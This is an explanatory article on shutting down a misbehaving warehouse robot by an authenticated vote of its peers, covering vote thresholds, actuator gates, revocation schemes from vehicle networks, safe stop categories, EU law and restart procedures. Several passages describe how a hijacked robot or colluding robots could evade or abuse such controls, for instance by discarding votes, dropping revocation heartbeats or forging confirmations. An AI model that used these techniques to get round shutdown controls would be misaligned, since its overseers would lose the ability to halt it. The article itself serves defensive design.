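# Shutting down a misbehaving robot by a vote of its peers: thresholds, time windows and failure modes

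## What is a shutdown by peer vote?

Shutdown by peer vote is a safety mechanism for groups of autonomous robots. The robots monitor one another, and when enough of them send authenticated messages against one member, a component on that member cuts off its motors. No operator has to notice the fault or press a button. The idea comes from security research on sensor and vehicle networks and from fault-tolerant computing, where a group of computers must agree even if some of them fail or send false information. Most published work is about stopping a machine from communicating with its group, and only a small part is about stopping it from moving.

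### A fleet of ten

Suppose ten robots carry crates through a warehouse, and Robot 10 leaves its lane and drives into an aisle where people work on foot. The other nine are its peers because they belong to the same group and none has standing command over it. Robot 10 is the target of the vote. All nine peers are eligible voters, meaning the rule counts their votes, and the operator has set the threshold at five votes.

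Robot 3 passes the entrance to the aisle, and its laser scanner detects a machine where there shouldn't be one according to the floor plan. Its software checks that the reading persists, identifies the machine as robot 10 and broadcasts a vote, which is a short message containing the identities of the sender and target, the time and a cryptographic proof of who sent it. Over the next few moments, robots 1, 4, 7 and 8 come within view and do the same.

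Robot 10 has an actuator gate, a small trusted component between the main computer and the motors. The gate checks the proof on each vote, looks up the sender in its list of nine peers and discards duplicates. It also discards votes that fall outside the voting window, the period within which votes must arrive to count together. On the fifth valid vote, the gate applies the brakes and stops passing drive commands to the motors, even if the main computer keeps issuing them. Braked wheels are this robot's safe state, the condition in which a stopped robot does the least harm.

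*New Strategies for Revocation in Ad-Hoc Networks* (Moore, Clulow and colleagues, 2007) divides the removal of a bad node (a device in the network) into three stages: detecting misbehaviour, deciding whether to remove the node, and carrying out the punishment. In the warehouse, robot 3's scan is part of detection, the gate's count is part of the decision, and the brakes carry out the punishment. Each stage can fail even when the others work. A fleet with excellent sensors can have a bad voting rule, and a correct decision won't stop a robot if its brakes do not engage. The paper deals almost entirely with the decision stage.

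### Faults, attackers and votes

Robot 10 may be in the wrong aisle because a wheel sensor has failed or because an attacker has taken over its computer. The danger to a person in the aisle is the same in both cases. *A Transparent Distributed Ledger-based Certificate Revocation Scheme for VANETs* (2020), a paper on networks of cars that exchange traffic data, makes the usual distinction between faulty and malicious nodes. A faulty node produces wrong data without malicious intent, for instance because its hardware is damaged, while a malicious node sends wrong data to exploit the system.

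The difference between a faulty robot and a compromised one matters a great deal when the robot can vote. A faulty robot may cast wrong votes or none, but it does so without a plan. A compromised robot is controlled by an attacker. It can lie, vote falsely or stay silent whenever that suits the attacker, and several compromised robots can coordinate their votes. Much of the literature calls both kinds "Byzantine", so a result about Byzantine robots may concern faulty robots, compromised ones or a mixture.

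Each vote needs proof of who sent it. Otherwise, someone who has hijacked robot 10 could forge votes from other robots against robot 3. One form of proof is a message authentication code, which requires two devices to share a secret key. The sender computes a short code from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the computation and checks that the results match. The code is proof only to the receiver, because a third robot doesn't have the key to check it and the receiver could have computed the code itself.

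A digital signature uses a pair of keys instead. The sender signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, so other robots can relay a signed vote and it still counts. If only the gate on robot 10 counts votes, nine shared keys are enough, one for each voter. If all ten robots must check one another's votes with shared keys, the fleet needs 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 keys, and a voter has to compute a separate code for every recipient. Signatures avoid this but require more computation, which most sensor nodes could not handle in 2007.

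Neither method shows that an accusation is true. This limit is a main theme of *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016). Authentication keeps out attackers without keys, but an insider with valid keys can send false data that passes every check.

The warehouse uses a k-of-n threshold, meaning the shutdown takes effect once k of the n eligible voters have voted within the window. Here n = 9 and k = 5, so the fifth vote is enough. Moore and colleagues instead describe removal once the votes exceed the threshold, so a threshold of five would take six votes.

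One vote would be far too few, because detectors make mistakes. A false positive occurs when a detector flags a good device as bad, and a false negative when it takes a bad device for a good one. *Fast exclusion of errant devices from vehicular networks* (Moore, Raya and colleagues, 2008) used these definitions for cars and stated the false-positive rate per minute, so a rate of 10% means a one in ten chance of a false accusation for each minute of contact. If each of the nine peers had that chance of wrongly accusing a healthy robot 10, and their errors were independent, the probability of at least one false accusation in a given minute would be 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. With k = 1, wrongful shutdowns would be so frequent that the fleet would hardly move. A higher k makes them rarer, but a dangerous robot then keeps driving until the k-th peer has seen it.

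Counting also presumes that nine identities belong to nine robots. In a Sybil attack, one attacker presents many identities. If a compromised robot 6 could enrol four invented robots as voters, it would command five votes and could stop any machine in the warehouse. A fixed list of members on every gate shuts out this simple form of the attack. Open swarms, which robots from different owners may join at any time, cannot rely on such a list, and fake identities are one of the risks that concern Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*. (A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a body whose membership and voting rules run as software.)

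### Exclusion, shutdown and other kinds of stop

Shutdown forces a misbehaving robot into its safe state. Most of the older work instead uses exclusion, which may leave the robot's motors running. The other nodes delete the keys they share with it, route messages around it, or put it on a blacklist.

The difference hardly matters for a temperature sensor, which can do little harm once everyone discards its readings. But a robot has mass and speed, so it can still do damage when its peers ignore its messages, and *RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) starts from this point. The grocery company Ocado's warehouse robots are about the size of washing machines and can move at 8 metres per second, and a compromised one could knock over shelves or crash into other robots. At that speed robot 10 would cover four metres in half a second. Exclusion might even make things worse, because peers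 that discard all of robot 10's messages also lose the position reports that help them keep clear of it.

Exclusion does help when a robot causes harm through its radio messages. In a simulation by Gandhi and colleagues, 10 compromised robots in a group of 125 sent false positions under other robots' names. The healthy robots steered to avoid robots that were not there, and so stayed away from their destination. Discarding the false messages would have undone most of this disruption without shutting off any robot's motors.

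*Secure Vehicular Communication Systems* (2009) describes a "kill" command that a central authority can send to a car's security module. *Eviction of Misbehaving and Faulty Nodes in Vehicular Networks* (Raya, Papadimitratos and colleagues, 2007) explains that such a command makes the module erase its cryptographic keys and halt, after which other cars ignore the car's messages. Despite its name, the command excludes the car from the network without affecting its engine or brakes, and the authority issues it without a vote.

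A human emergency stop and a peer vote can use the same brakes to stop the robot, but one authorized person triggers the emergency stop by pressing a button. A fleet with a peer vote still needs the button, because the vote fails when too few honest peers are in range.

Swarm robots also vote on their work. In the best-of-n problem, a standard problem in the field, a swarm must choose the most suitable of n options, and a robot whose option loses keeps working with the rest. A shutdown vote is different because it decides whether to shut down one member, and an attacker who controls that member will try to block the vote.

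### Why peers, and why that is dangerous

Peers are close enough to observe misbehavior directly. In an example from Moore and colleagues in 2007, one node accuses another of making contradictory statements about its location, and the accused node denies making them. A distant base station, however trustworthy, can conclude only that one of the two is misbehaving. The warehouse operator has a similar problem. The control room screen may show the position that robot 10 reports, which an attacker can falsify, whereas robot 3 measures that position independently.

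Peers can also act faster than a central authority. The conventional remedy in vehicle networks is a certificate revocation list, a signed list of credentials that are no longer valid. *Secure Vehicular Communication Systems* gives the example of an authority issuing a list once a day. Until the next list arrives, other cars continue to accept the misbehaving car's credentials. In *On the Distribution and Revocation of Cryptographic Keys in Sensor Networks*, Chan, Gligor and colleagues (2005) expected neighbouring sensors to decide faster because they need mainly local broadcasts, which use few resources. They also valued having no single point of failure, since a central authority is an attractive target.

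How quickly a shutdown happens still depends on the design. *IPEK* (2026), a trust-scoring scheme for vehicles, revokes a vehicle only after three consecutive scores below a limit, taken 50 seconds apart. Revocation therefore takes at least 100 seconds from the first low score, and in that time a robot moving at 8 metres per second could travel 800 metres.

Peers can shut down a robot without an operator's approval, which makes them both useful and dangerous. Chan and colleagues warned that captured nodes could collude to remove legitimate nodes by following the removal procedure correctly. With the threshold at five, five compromised robots in the fleet of ten could brake the other five one after another, and every vote would come from an eligible voter with a valid key.

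To limit this danger, Raya and colleagues let only the certification authority revoke a car's keys. In their design, neighbours can warn one another about a misbehaving car and ignore it for as long as they are in contact with it. Even this temporary measure assumes that honest cars outnumber attackers in the neighbourhood. Moore and colleagues, in their 2008 paper, doubted that this is always true, because attackers who are rare on the road as a whole can still form a local majority for a while. The compromise carries over only partly to robots, because a brief false shutdown stops a machine, perhaps in someone's way, while a brief false exclusion reduces a car's influence in the network.

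### From sensor nodes to robots

Peer voting of this kind began in sensor networks, sets of cheap radio devices that an owner scatters over an area to take measurements. In a 2003 scheme, which Chan and colleagues recount in a 2005 paper, every node that shares a key with a given target carries a preloaded vote against it. Once a set number of these nodes have broadcast their votes, every node that shares a key with the target erases that key. The 2005 paper set out what such a protocol must guarantee when some participants are hostile, and the same line of work introduced voting sessions to keep old votes from piling up. In 2007 Moore and colleagues proposed two alternatives. Under re-election, a node needs regular approval from its neighbours to stay in the network. Under mutual removal, which they called suicide, a single accuser can remove a target, but only by removing itself as well.

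Olsen and Siegelmann (2007) made an early suggestion of actual shutdown in *A Multi-Agent System that Attains Longevity via Death*, which simulated software agents on a three-dimensional grid. A healthy agent sends a "Please Die" signal when another invades its space, and an agent that receives enough of these signals ends itself. The paper suggested that cooperative robots could likewise convince a dangerous robot to power itself off. This works only if the target complies. An attacker's software would ignore the request, which is why the gate on robot 10 sits outside the main computer's control.

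Vehicle researchers took up local voting in 2007 and 2008, and swarm robotics followed much later. In a 2023 scheme that Zakir and colleagues build on, robots deposit tokens to report a measurement. If a robot's reports differ too much from the group's, it runs out of tokens and loses its influence. In *RoboRebound* (2025), each robot needs fresh approvals from its peers to keep running. In the 2026 experiment, robots submitted lists of suspects, and the swarm removed any robot named on at least half of the lists.

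Commercial warehouse fleets are in service, but the evidence for peer voting comes from simulations and laboratory prototypes. For cars, *A Transparent Distributed Ledger-based Certificate Revocation Scheme for VANETs* found in 2020 that the standards defined revocation lists for the trusted authorities but no specific method for revoking vehicles. The 2008 comparison of voting with a form of mutual removal used 150 simulated cars in a square 2.4 kilometres on each side. In 2026, *IPEK* still relied on a simulator that delivered every message directly to all receivers in range, without modelling the radio channel.

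Robotics research has gone further, but only on separate parts of the problem. Zakir and colleagues tested their vote mainly in simulation, with some demonstrations on real robots, and their vote decides which robots belong to the swarm. Gandhi and colleagues fitted a wheeled robot with two trusted chips, at about €3 each, and measured whether the chips could keep up with the cryptography. They used simulation to test how well the system contains attackers. In their design, peers grant or withhold approval rather than vote against a target. A gate that brakes a robot when its peers accuse it, like the one on robot 10, would combine parts that the two groups built and tested separately.

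## How does a vote become a physical stop, and how is the stop undone?

When robot 3's scanner picks up robot 10 misbehaving, robot 3 sends its vote by radio, the votes are counted, and if there are enough, a switch triggers robot 10's brakes. An attacker who controls robot 10 will try to interfere with all three steps. After robot 10 stops, somebody has to find out whether the votes were right and decide when it may drive again.

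### What a vote contains

A shutdown vote needs six fields. Five of them each block a particular attack, and the sixth records the reason for the vote, which people use when they review the stop.

| Field | In the warehouse | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | Robot 3 | Send one robot's vote five times and pass it off as five votes |
| Target | Robot 10 | Redirect a genuine vote to robot 4 |
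| Session number | Today's mission | Replay votes from an earlier mission |
| Time or counter | 14:07:31, or robot 3's 18th vote | Replay a vote from earlier in the same mission |
| Reason | Wrong aisle, with the measured position | Nothing at the gate, but a reviewer would have no claim to check |
| Authentication code | A short code or signature over all the other fields | Forge votes or alter any field |

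The code has to cover every other field. If it left out the target, a hijacked robot relaying robot 3's genuine vote could change "robot 10" to "robot 4", and the code would still be valid. The code should also cover a fixed marker for the message type, as in Gandhi and colleagues' design, so that nobody can reuse a code from another type of message in a vote.

The renewal tokens, the short-lived approvals that a robot needs to keep running, also name both the issuer and the recipient. Otherwise a compromised robot could approve itself or share its tokens with accomplices. The time on a token comes from the recipient's own trusted chip, so the fleet doesn't have to synchronize its clocks. This works for tokens because a robot needs them and will supply the time to get them. A compromised robot would not supply a timestamp for votes against it. Votes therefore need either a time that the whole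 fleet receives from an outside source or a counter that each voter raises with every vote. A counter exposes a repeated vote, but it doesn't reveal that an attacker has held a vote back for an hour before delivering it.

For their shared-key codes, Gandhi and colleagues use a single key per mission instead of a separate key for every pair of robots. Every trusted chip in the fleet holds the key and can therefore check any token, but no main computer can read the key. Each code takes up only 8 bytes. However, an attacker who extracts the key from one robot's chip can forge messages from every robot. With separate keys, the same theft would yield only the keys that robot shares with others.

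Alternatively, each robot can sign its votes. *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023), a paper on robots that accuse one another, assumes that a central authority gives each robot an identity before deployment, which the robot uses to sign its own messages and check its neighbours' messages. An investigator can check a signed vote months later without holding any secret. Signatures are therefore worth the extra computation if the votes may become evidence in a dispute, or if the other robots must also exclude robot 10 from the network.

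### The actuator gate

The gate counts the votes because a hijacked main computer would ignore them. The operator cannot rely on such a computer's reports either. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, notes that a robot with compromised firmware may follow abnormal trajectories while its high-level logic appears normal. The survey's remedies include hardware interlocks and limits on motor commands.

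An actuator gate is an interlock that runs one fixed program, which nobody can change over the air. The main computer lacks this protection because it has to stay reprogrammable for new missions, and an attacker can use the same access. The gate checks the sender, proof and time of each vote, and checks that the target and session number match its own. It stores the accepted voters as a set, so each voter counts only once, and stops the robot when the set has five members.

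At that moment the gate must also latch, meaning it stays stopped until an authorized person resets it. Without a latch, robot 10 would drive off again as soon as the votes against it expired. The latch should be stored in memory that survives a power cut, or an attacker could clear it by switching the robot off and on.

The gate must be wired so that every path to the motors runs through it and the main computer cannot reset it. The votes must also reach the gate, which is harder to ensure. If the main computer operates the radio, it can discard every vote before it reaches the gate. *Efficient, Scalable, and Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in VANETs* (2018) raises this objection to vehicle schemes that send a "self-revocation" order to a trusted module in the car. The designer can give the gate its own receiver or, as Gandhi and colleagues do, route all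 radio traffic through it. Neither arrangement helps against a jammer or a broken antenna. Only a robot that stops when it receives no signal is safe against those, and that rule has its own drawbacks.

Gates also cost money and take effort to design. *GeoShield* (2025), which covers fault recovery in control systems spread over several regions, avoids trusted hardware because such hardware is hard to deploy at large scale. Gandhi and colleagues concede that their chips are much easier to add to new robots than to existing ones. A fleet owner who cannot open up the robots to install gates can use only exclusion and the emergency-stop button.

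### Self-revocation in vehicles

Vehicle researchers have studied for years how to make a machine act against whoever controls it, although their machines delete their cryptographic keys and keep driving. One reason for this work is that other ways of ending trust in a car can be too slow. Under the European rules that *A Transparent Distributed Ledger-based Certificate Revocation Scheme for VANETs* describes, a car can load three months of certificates in advance, and a misbehaving car stays trusted until they run out. Revocation lists are faster, but *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) notes that a car may enter and leave the radio range of a compromised one before the list arrives.

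In self-revocation, a trusted component in the car holds all the car's credentials and disables them when ordered to. Förster, Löhr and colleagues proposed this in *REWIRE* for cars that keep changing their pseudonyms, the temporary identities that protect drivers from tracking. The authority broadcasts an order against the pseudonym that signed a bad message, without learning whose it is, and only the component holding that pseudonym reacts.

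*Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* (Whitefield, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a revocation sequence that starts when cars report a misbehaving neighbour to a central authority. Once the reports reach a threshold, the authority signs and broadcasts an order. The reported car's trusted component then deletes its pseudonyms, and the car sends back a confirmation. The reports resemble votes, but the authority counts them and can overrule them.

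The order in their model consists of the command "revoke", the pseudonym, a reason and the authority's signature. It has no time field and hardly needs one, because pseudonyms are disposable and replaying an order against a deleted pseudonym has no effect. Robot 10, however, keeps its name after a repair, so an attacker who had recorded five votes against it could replay them to stop it again after every restart. A shutdown vote therefore needs to include the session number and the time.

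Whitefield and colleagues then examined two versions of REWIRE with a program that searches protocol models for attacks. In the simpler version, a car could escape revocation by changing its pseudonym, a flaw the designers had already noticed. In the other version, they found a previously unreported flaw that let an attacker forge the confirmation, so the authority would treat a car that was still active as revoked. In the warehouse, a forged confirmation would make the control-room screen show robot 10 as braked while it was still moving. The repaired protocol uses an additional key pair for confirmations and passed every check. To prevent such forgery, an actuator gate should authenticate its "stopped" message with a key that the main computer cannot use.

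The 2017 analysis assumed that cars cannot ignore revocation orders. Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials*, instead let the attacker delay or drop any message on its way to the trusted component. In their scheme, the authority regularly broadcasts a signed heartbeat that contains the current time and a list of pseudonyms to revoke. The component has no trustworthy clock, so it takes the time from the heartbeats and stamps it on every message the car sends. Other cars reject messages older than a set tolerance, T.

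An attacker can therefore drop the heartbeats that name its car, but doing so stops the car's clock. If the authority orders the revocation at time t, the component will never stamp a message later than t, because every later heartbeat names its pseudonym and would disable it. Receivers accept such messages until their own clocks pass t + T. Since these clocks may lag behind the authority's by up to T, the last message can get through at t + 2T. The same kind of protocol-checking program proved the underlying properties.

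They also simulated 400 vehicles, a tenth of them malicious, with T set to 30 seconds and the upper bound at 60. The network was so poor that only a fifth of the heartbeats arrived without delay. When the vehicles passed on every heartbeat they received, the median revocation took 17 seconds. When the malicious vehicles dropped the heartbeats that named them, the median rose to 32 seconds, and 99% of these revocations took effect within 40 seconds.

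Thirty-two seconds is tolerable for a car that sends false traffic warnings. Robot 10, at 8 metres per second, would cover 256 metres in that time. It would also keep driving afterwards, because the guarantee depends on other cars rejecting stale messages, which does not stop the robot's motors. To turn the scheme into a shutdown, the gate would need its own timer and would have to cut the motors when the heartbeats stop. Scopelliti and colleagues describe a variant with a trusted clock that disables the car's credentials when the heartbeats stop.

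### A safe state for each kind of machine

The gate's last step depends on the machine it sits in. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarizes. Category 0 cuts power to the motors immediately. Category 1 brakes the machine under control with the power on, then cuts the power once the machine has stopped. Category 2 also stops the machine under control but leaves the power on afterward.

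A category 0 stop is nearly enough for a wheeled robot on a flat floor, but the robot can coast once its power is cut, so it should also have brakes that engage when the power fails. If the brakes slow it by 4 metres per second every second, a robot moving at 8 metres per second needs two seconds and 8 metres to stop after the fifth vote. Braking more gently keeps the crates on board but lengthens that distance.

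A robot arm holding a load may drop when it loses power. The engineering note *Stop Categories* warns that vertical axes can collapse and will probably need a mechanical brake. According to an Omron safety manual, the emergency-stop button on one industrial arm triggers a category 1 stop, while all but one type of fault in the stop function lead to a category 0 stop. A gate could likewise try a controlled stop first and cut the power if the arm doesn't slow down as it should.

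A flying drone cannot safely switch off in midair, so its usual safe state is a controlled landing. Where it lands also matters. In July 2023 a technical fault interrupted a light show of 500 drones in Melbourne, and as many as 440 of them tried to make emergency landings in the Yarra River. Almost 350 were lost in the water, according to *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, a paper from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi. A landing in a crowd could do more harm than the fault that led to the vote.

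Legged robots are an intermediate case between arms and drones. A robot on two or four legs uses its motors to stay upright, so a category 0 stop makes it collapse, perhaps onto the person the vote was meant to protect. Lowering the body to the floor before cutting power is safer, but even this may fail on a staircase.

All these gentler stops require someone or something to steer the machine while it brakes, lands or sits down, and the attacker may control the main computer. TII describes runtime assurance, in which a simple, predictable controller supervises a complex one and can take over from it. A gate can hand control to such a backup, which can then land a drone. But the backup needs its own sensors and far more code than a vote counter, so it is more likely to have bugs and harder to trust. Peer shutdown is therefore much easier to justify for wheeled robots than for flying ones.

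### Emergency-stop standards and the law

A peer vote also differs formally from an emergency stop, which a single human action must be able to initiate under the 2006 edition of ISO 13850 (ISO, 2006). The current edition (ISO, 2015) covers all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The peer vote fits better among protective stops, such as those triggered by a safety mat when someone steps on it. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* calls for both a protective stop and an independent emergency stop on every robot system. The emergency-stop button should therefore act on the brakes through its own circuit, so that it still works if the gate's vote counter has crashed.

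*Stop Categories* explains that the standards also rule out category 2 for emergency stops, though they permit it for ordinary ones. It would be a poor choice for a hijacked robot anyway, because the motors stay powered and the robot stays still only as long as its controller holds it in place.

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system can halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. Gandhi and colleagues cited this article as a legal duty to provide a safe mode. It no longer applies so simply to robots, because a regulation of July 2026 took AI built into machinery out of the direct scope of the Act's high-risk rules, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) instead requires the European Commission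 to add health and safety requirements for such AI to the Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230.

For AI that remains under the high-risk rules, those rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive earlier, on 20 January 2027, and creates a high-risk category for safety functions that use AI, according to AIplusInfo's *Introduction to Robot Safety Standards*. A gate that counts authenticated messages contains no AI, but the detector that makes robot 3 vote may well use it, so a manufacturer would have to decide whether the detector is part of the safety function. Article 14 concerns human oversight, so a vote among robots would not satisfy it without a stop control for people.

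### Suspension, removal and vindication

The gate on robot 10 cannot distinguish between a broken sensor, a hijacking and five false accusations, so it should only suspend the robot, and a person should decide whether to remove it permanently. RCAN, a small open specification for messages between robots, separates suspension from permanent removal in its registry. According to RCAN's *Robot Identity Revocation*, the owner can lift a "suspended" status but can never undo a "revoked" one. When the registry revokes a robot, the other robots must delete its keys and reject its messages. The owner decides on revocation without a vote, and it does not stop the robot's motors.

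As an exception, RCAN requires other robots to accept an emergency-stop message from a revoked robot, since it may have noticed a real danger, but to reject its message to resume. Making a stop easier than a restart is sound for a single machine. But a fleet that relies on a vote threshold, like the one in the warehouse, cannot also obey every stop message from a robot it has just voted out. If it did, one compromised robot could halt the others by itself, however many votes the gates required.

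Some schemes offer milder measures. *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (2025), which deals with uncrewed military vehicles, distinguishes between evicting a captured vehicle and withdrawing a single permission. After a doubtful stop, the warehouse operator could similarly let robot 10 carry crates again but not vote.

Liu, Nishiyama and colleagues designed a scheme to automatically clear falsely accused devices in networks where phones and laptops relay one another's messages (*Cluster-Based Certificate Revocation with Vindication Capability for Mobile Ad Hoc Networks*, 2013). One accusation puts a device on the blacklist, which excludes it from the network by revoking its certificate. The accuser goes on a warning list and can still communicate, but it can't accuse any other device.

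The nodes form clusters, and the head of each cluster watches the members within its radio range. If a head finds one of its members on the blacklist but has seen no attack from it, the head asks the central authority to restore that member. The authority then moves the member to the warning list and puts the head there too. Nodes on the warning list cannot accuse others, so one false accusation can leave two honest nodes unable to accuse.

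With every accusation, honest or not, the warning list grows, and in time nobody would be left to accuse the real attackers. The authority therefore goes on collecting accusations for a while after the first one, 10 seconds in the simulations. If at least K neighbours accuse the same node, the authority concludes that the first accuser was right and takes it off the list. To choose K, Liu and colleagues suppose that each of N neighbours joins in a false accusation with probability p, and otherwise accuses correctly. The chance of releasing a liar is then

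P(false release) = Σ (from i = K to N) C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i neighbours out of N. Swapping p and 1 − p gives the chance of releasing an honest accuser. The gap between the two is widest when K is half of N. With 15 neighbours and p = 0.3, for example, K = 8 releases about 95% of honest accusers and 5% of liars. With K = 4 nearly every honest accuser gets out, but so do 70% of the liars.

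Liu and colleagues tested the scheme in a simulated area of one square kilometre with a radio range of 250 metres. In a network of 100 nodes, the warning list ended up with about as many entries as there were malicious nodes, so most honest accusers had regained their rights. With 50 honest nodes and up to 50 attackers, the scheme removed an attacker in less than 50 seconds, faster than a conventional voting scheme. When 5% of the nodes were malicious, the authority classified every accuser correctly. Accuracy fell when there were more than K liars and they happened to gather in one place.

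The formula favors attackers because it treats false accusations as independent, when a coalition coordinates them. The scheme also assumes that a cluster head detects every attack by its members. In a warehouse, a robot on the other side of a shelf may have seen nothing, and it would be reckless to release robot 10's brakes for that reason. Automatic vindication is reasonable for restoring a network certificate, since the authority can withdraw it again within seconds. For motors, it should at most tell the operator that the votes look doubtful.

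### Who may restart the robot

Vehicle schemes use an outside check to restore trust. In Scopelliti and colleagues' design, a disabled component works again only if the infrastructure authorizes it, for instance after the vehicle has been reset and enrolled again. *CATS* (2025), a trust framework for cooperating vehicles, imposes a timeout, but an owner can restore full trust at once by having the car inspected at an approved station. A timeout alone would suit robot 10 badly, because a broken wheel sensor would still be broken when the timeout ended, and an attacker could wait until then.

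Machine-safety practice also separates the reset from the restart. The reset is a deliberate manual action on a dedicated device. It must not start any movement, which requires a further command. On the industrial arm described by Omron, the user must confirm that no hazard is present before releasing the emergency-stop button.

For robot 10, somebody should walk to the aisle, make sure nobody is in the way, and inspect the machine. If anyone suspects an attack, a technician reinstalls the main computer's software from a clean copy, because resetting the gate does not remove an intruder. The gate then clears its set of voters and starts a new session, so the old votes no longer count. Restarting robots remotely would save time, especially in a fleet of several hundred, but the control room may not see the whole aisle, and anyone who stole an operator's password could release every stopped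 robot from a distance. Peers should not be able to restart a robot by vote either, because five compromised robots could use that vote to release a compromised robot.

Whoever decides on the reset needs a record that robot 10's main computer could not have altered. It should include every vote the gate accepted, with all six fields, and every vote it rejected, with the reason. Twenty votes with bad codes suggest a forger. If five valid votes came from robots that were all at the other end of the building, a coalition or a shared software fault is more likely. The motor commands and sensor readings from the minute before the stop show whether robot 10 was where the voters reported it to be. The log should also name the person who carried out the reset.

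Gandhi and colleagues make this kind of record hard to alter by chaining the entries. Each entry gets a hash, a short digital fingerprint computed from the entry and the previous hash. Changing an old entry therefore changes every later hash, and a trusted chip keeps the newest one. *A Transparent Distributed Ledger-based Certificate Revocation Scheme for VANETs* writes revocations to a shared ledger that every participant can check, because nobody can verify the contents of an ordinary revocation list if an attacker has taken over its publisher. A warehouse could have each gate send copies of its log entries to several peers, which would make it hard for an operator who had improperly stopped or restarted a robot to erase the evidence.

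## How reliable is one robot's accusation of another?

Robot 3's vote against robot 10 rests on a laser scan. The gate can check that robot 3 sent the vote, but it cannot check the scan. If the vote is wrong, the cause may also affect the other voters, so five votes can be weaker evidence than they seem.

### What one robot can prove about another

The best evidence is a contradiction that the target has signed. Suppose robot 10 signs one message that places it in aisle 2 at 14:07:31 and another that places it in aisle 6 at the same second. Anyone who checks the two signatures can see that at least one message is false. Physical limits expose other contradictions. A robot with a top speed of 8 metres per second covers at most 32 metres in four seconds, so something is wrong if it signs two positions 100 metres apart with timestamps four seconds apart.

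Such a contradiction proves only that robot 10's private key was used to sign a false message. The cause may be a software bug, a hijacking, or a thief who copied the key to another device. In each case the group has good reason to exclude the key from the network. Shutting down robot 10 is harder to justify, because it may be driving normally while another device uses its key to send false messages.

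Moore and colleagues found that such proof is rare, because it requires nodes to sign many messages and a bad node seldom has to incriminate itself. More often, the evidence convinces only one party. A shared-key code, for example, convinces only its receiver, and distance bounding convinces only the robot that measures the distance. Suppose robot 3 sends robot 10 a random challenge and times the reply. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres per nanosecond, so a round trip of 200 nanoseconds means that robot 10 is at most 30 metres away. If robot 10 claims to be 50 metres away, robot 3 knows the claim is false but can't prove to the others what its timer measured.

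The weakest evidence is observation without proof, which the accused can deny. In a scheme called Watchdog, network nodes listen to check whether their neighbours pass messages on. A missing message proves little, because messages get lost for many reasons other than malice. Moore and colleagues thought it foolish to remove a node on one such unsupported claim.

For most physical misbehaviour, the only evidence is what other robots observed. A robot signs its messages but not its movements, so robot 10 leaves no signed evidence when it turns into the wrong aisle. Robot 3 can attach its scan of the turn to its vote, but a compromised robot 3 could have invented the scan. Signed position reports help only if robot 10 lies in them, and a hijacked robot can drive at a person while reporting its true position.

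A peer also cannot see what the target's sensors showed. Robot 10 may have swerved into the aisle because a crate fell in front of it, out of robot 3's sight. *Managing Byzantine Robots via Blockchain Technology* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2018) has the same gap. In its simulations, 20 robots drove over a floor of black and white tiles and had to agree on the more common colour. Each robot read the tile beneath it, where no other robot could check the reading at that moment. The robots recorded their votes on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose old entries are very hard to alter, but the ledger could not show whether a robot's report matched the tile. Peers can learn more by replaying a robot's log if trusted hardware recorded the sensor readings, although those readings can still be wrong if, for example, tape covered the camera lens.

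### How robots detect faults in one another

The survey by van der Heijden and colleagues lists three general ways to detect an attack: by known attack patterns, by unusual behaviour, or by departures from a specification. The warehouse has a specification, since its floor plan shows where robot 10 may drive. Robot swarms often work without a specification, so researchers have mostly compared a robot's behaviour with what its neighbours expect.

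The simplest thing a robot can expect from its peers is a regular sign of life. *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* describes a system by Christensen and colleagues in which robots try to flash their lights in unison, like fireflies, and a neighbour notices when one stops. This catches a dead robot, which matters in tasks where the others follow it. *Bugs with Features* (2025), which deals with robots that move together by sight, counts a permanently stopped robot that its neighbours don't recognise as faulty among the most severe failures. But a shutdown vote is meant for a dangerous robot that is still moving, and this check can miss it because it may still be flashing on time.

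Another approach is to predict what a healthy robot would do. Millard, Timmis and Winfield ran a simulation of a real robot and compared the two, using partial motor failure as the test fault. The simulation gradually drifted from the real robot even when nothing was wrong, so they had to restart it periodically from the robot's actual state to reduce false positives.

*Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* (Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis, 2017) describes robots that learn during the mission what most of the group is doing and treat rare behaviour as a sign of a fault, without using a model of correct behaviour. Each robot measures the distance and direction of neighbours within a metre and reduces each neighbour's behaviour to six yes-or-no features. Two features record whether the neighbour has had other robots close by, and one records whether it has moved.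 The other three record whether it turns while moving, whether it does so near other robots, and whether it does so alone. The robots exchange these features and adopt the majority value for each.

Every robot then runs an algorithm modelled on the immune system. Each pattern of six features stimulates two simulated populations of cells, one that attacks and one that restrains the attackers. If a pattern is common in the group, the restraining cells win and the robot classifies it as normal. If it is rare, the attacking cells win and the robot classifies it as abnormal. The robot repeats this every tenth of a second for nine seconds and takes the majority result.

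The robots vote in the tenth second. Once a robot has received more than five votes on a neighbour, whether "normal" or "abnormal", it records the outcome and passes it on. The robots then clear their lists and start again, so a verdict takes about ten seconds. A small laboratory robot hardly moves in that time, but robot 10 could cover 80 metres.

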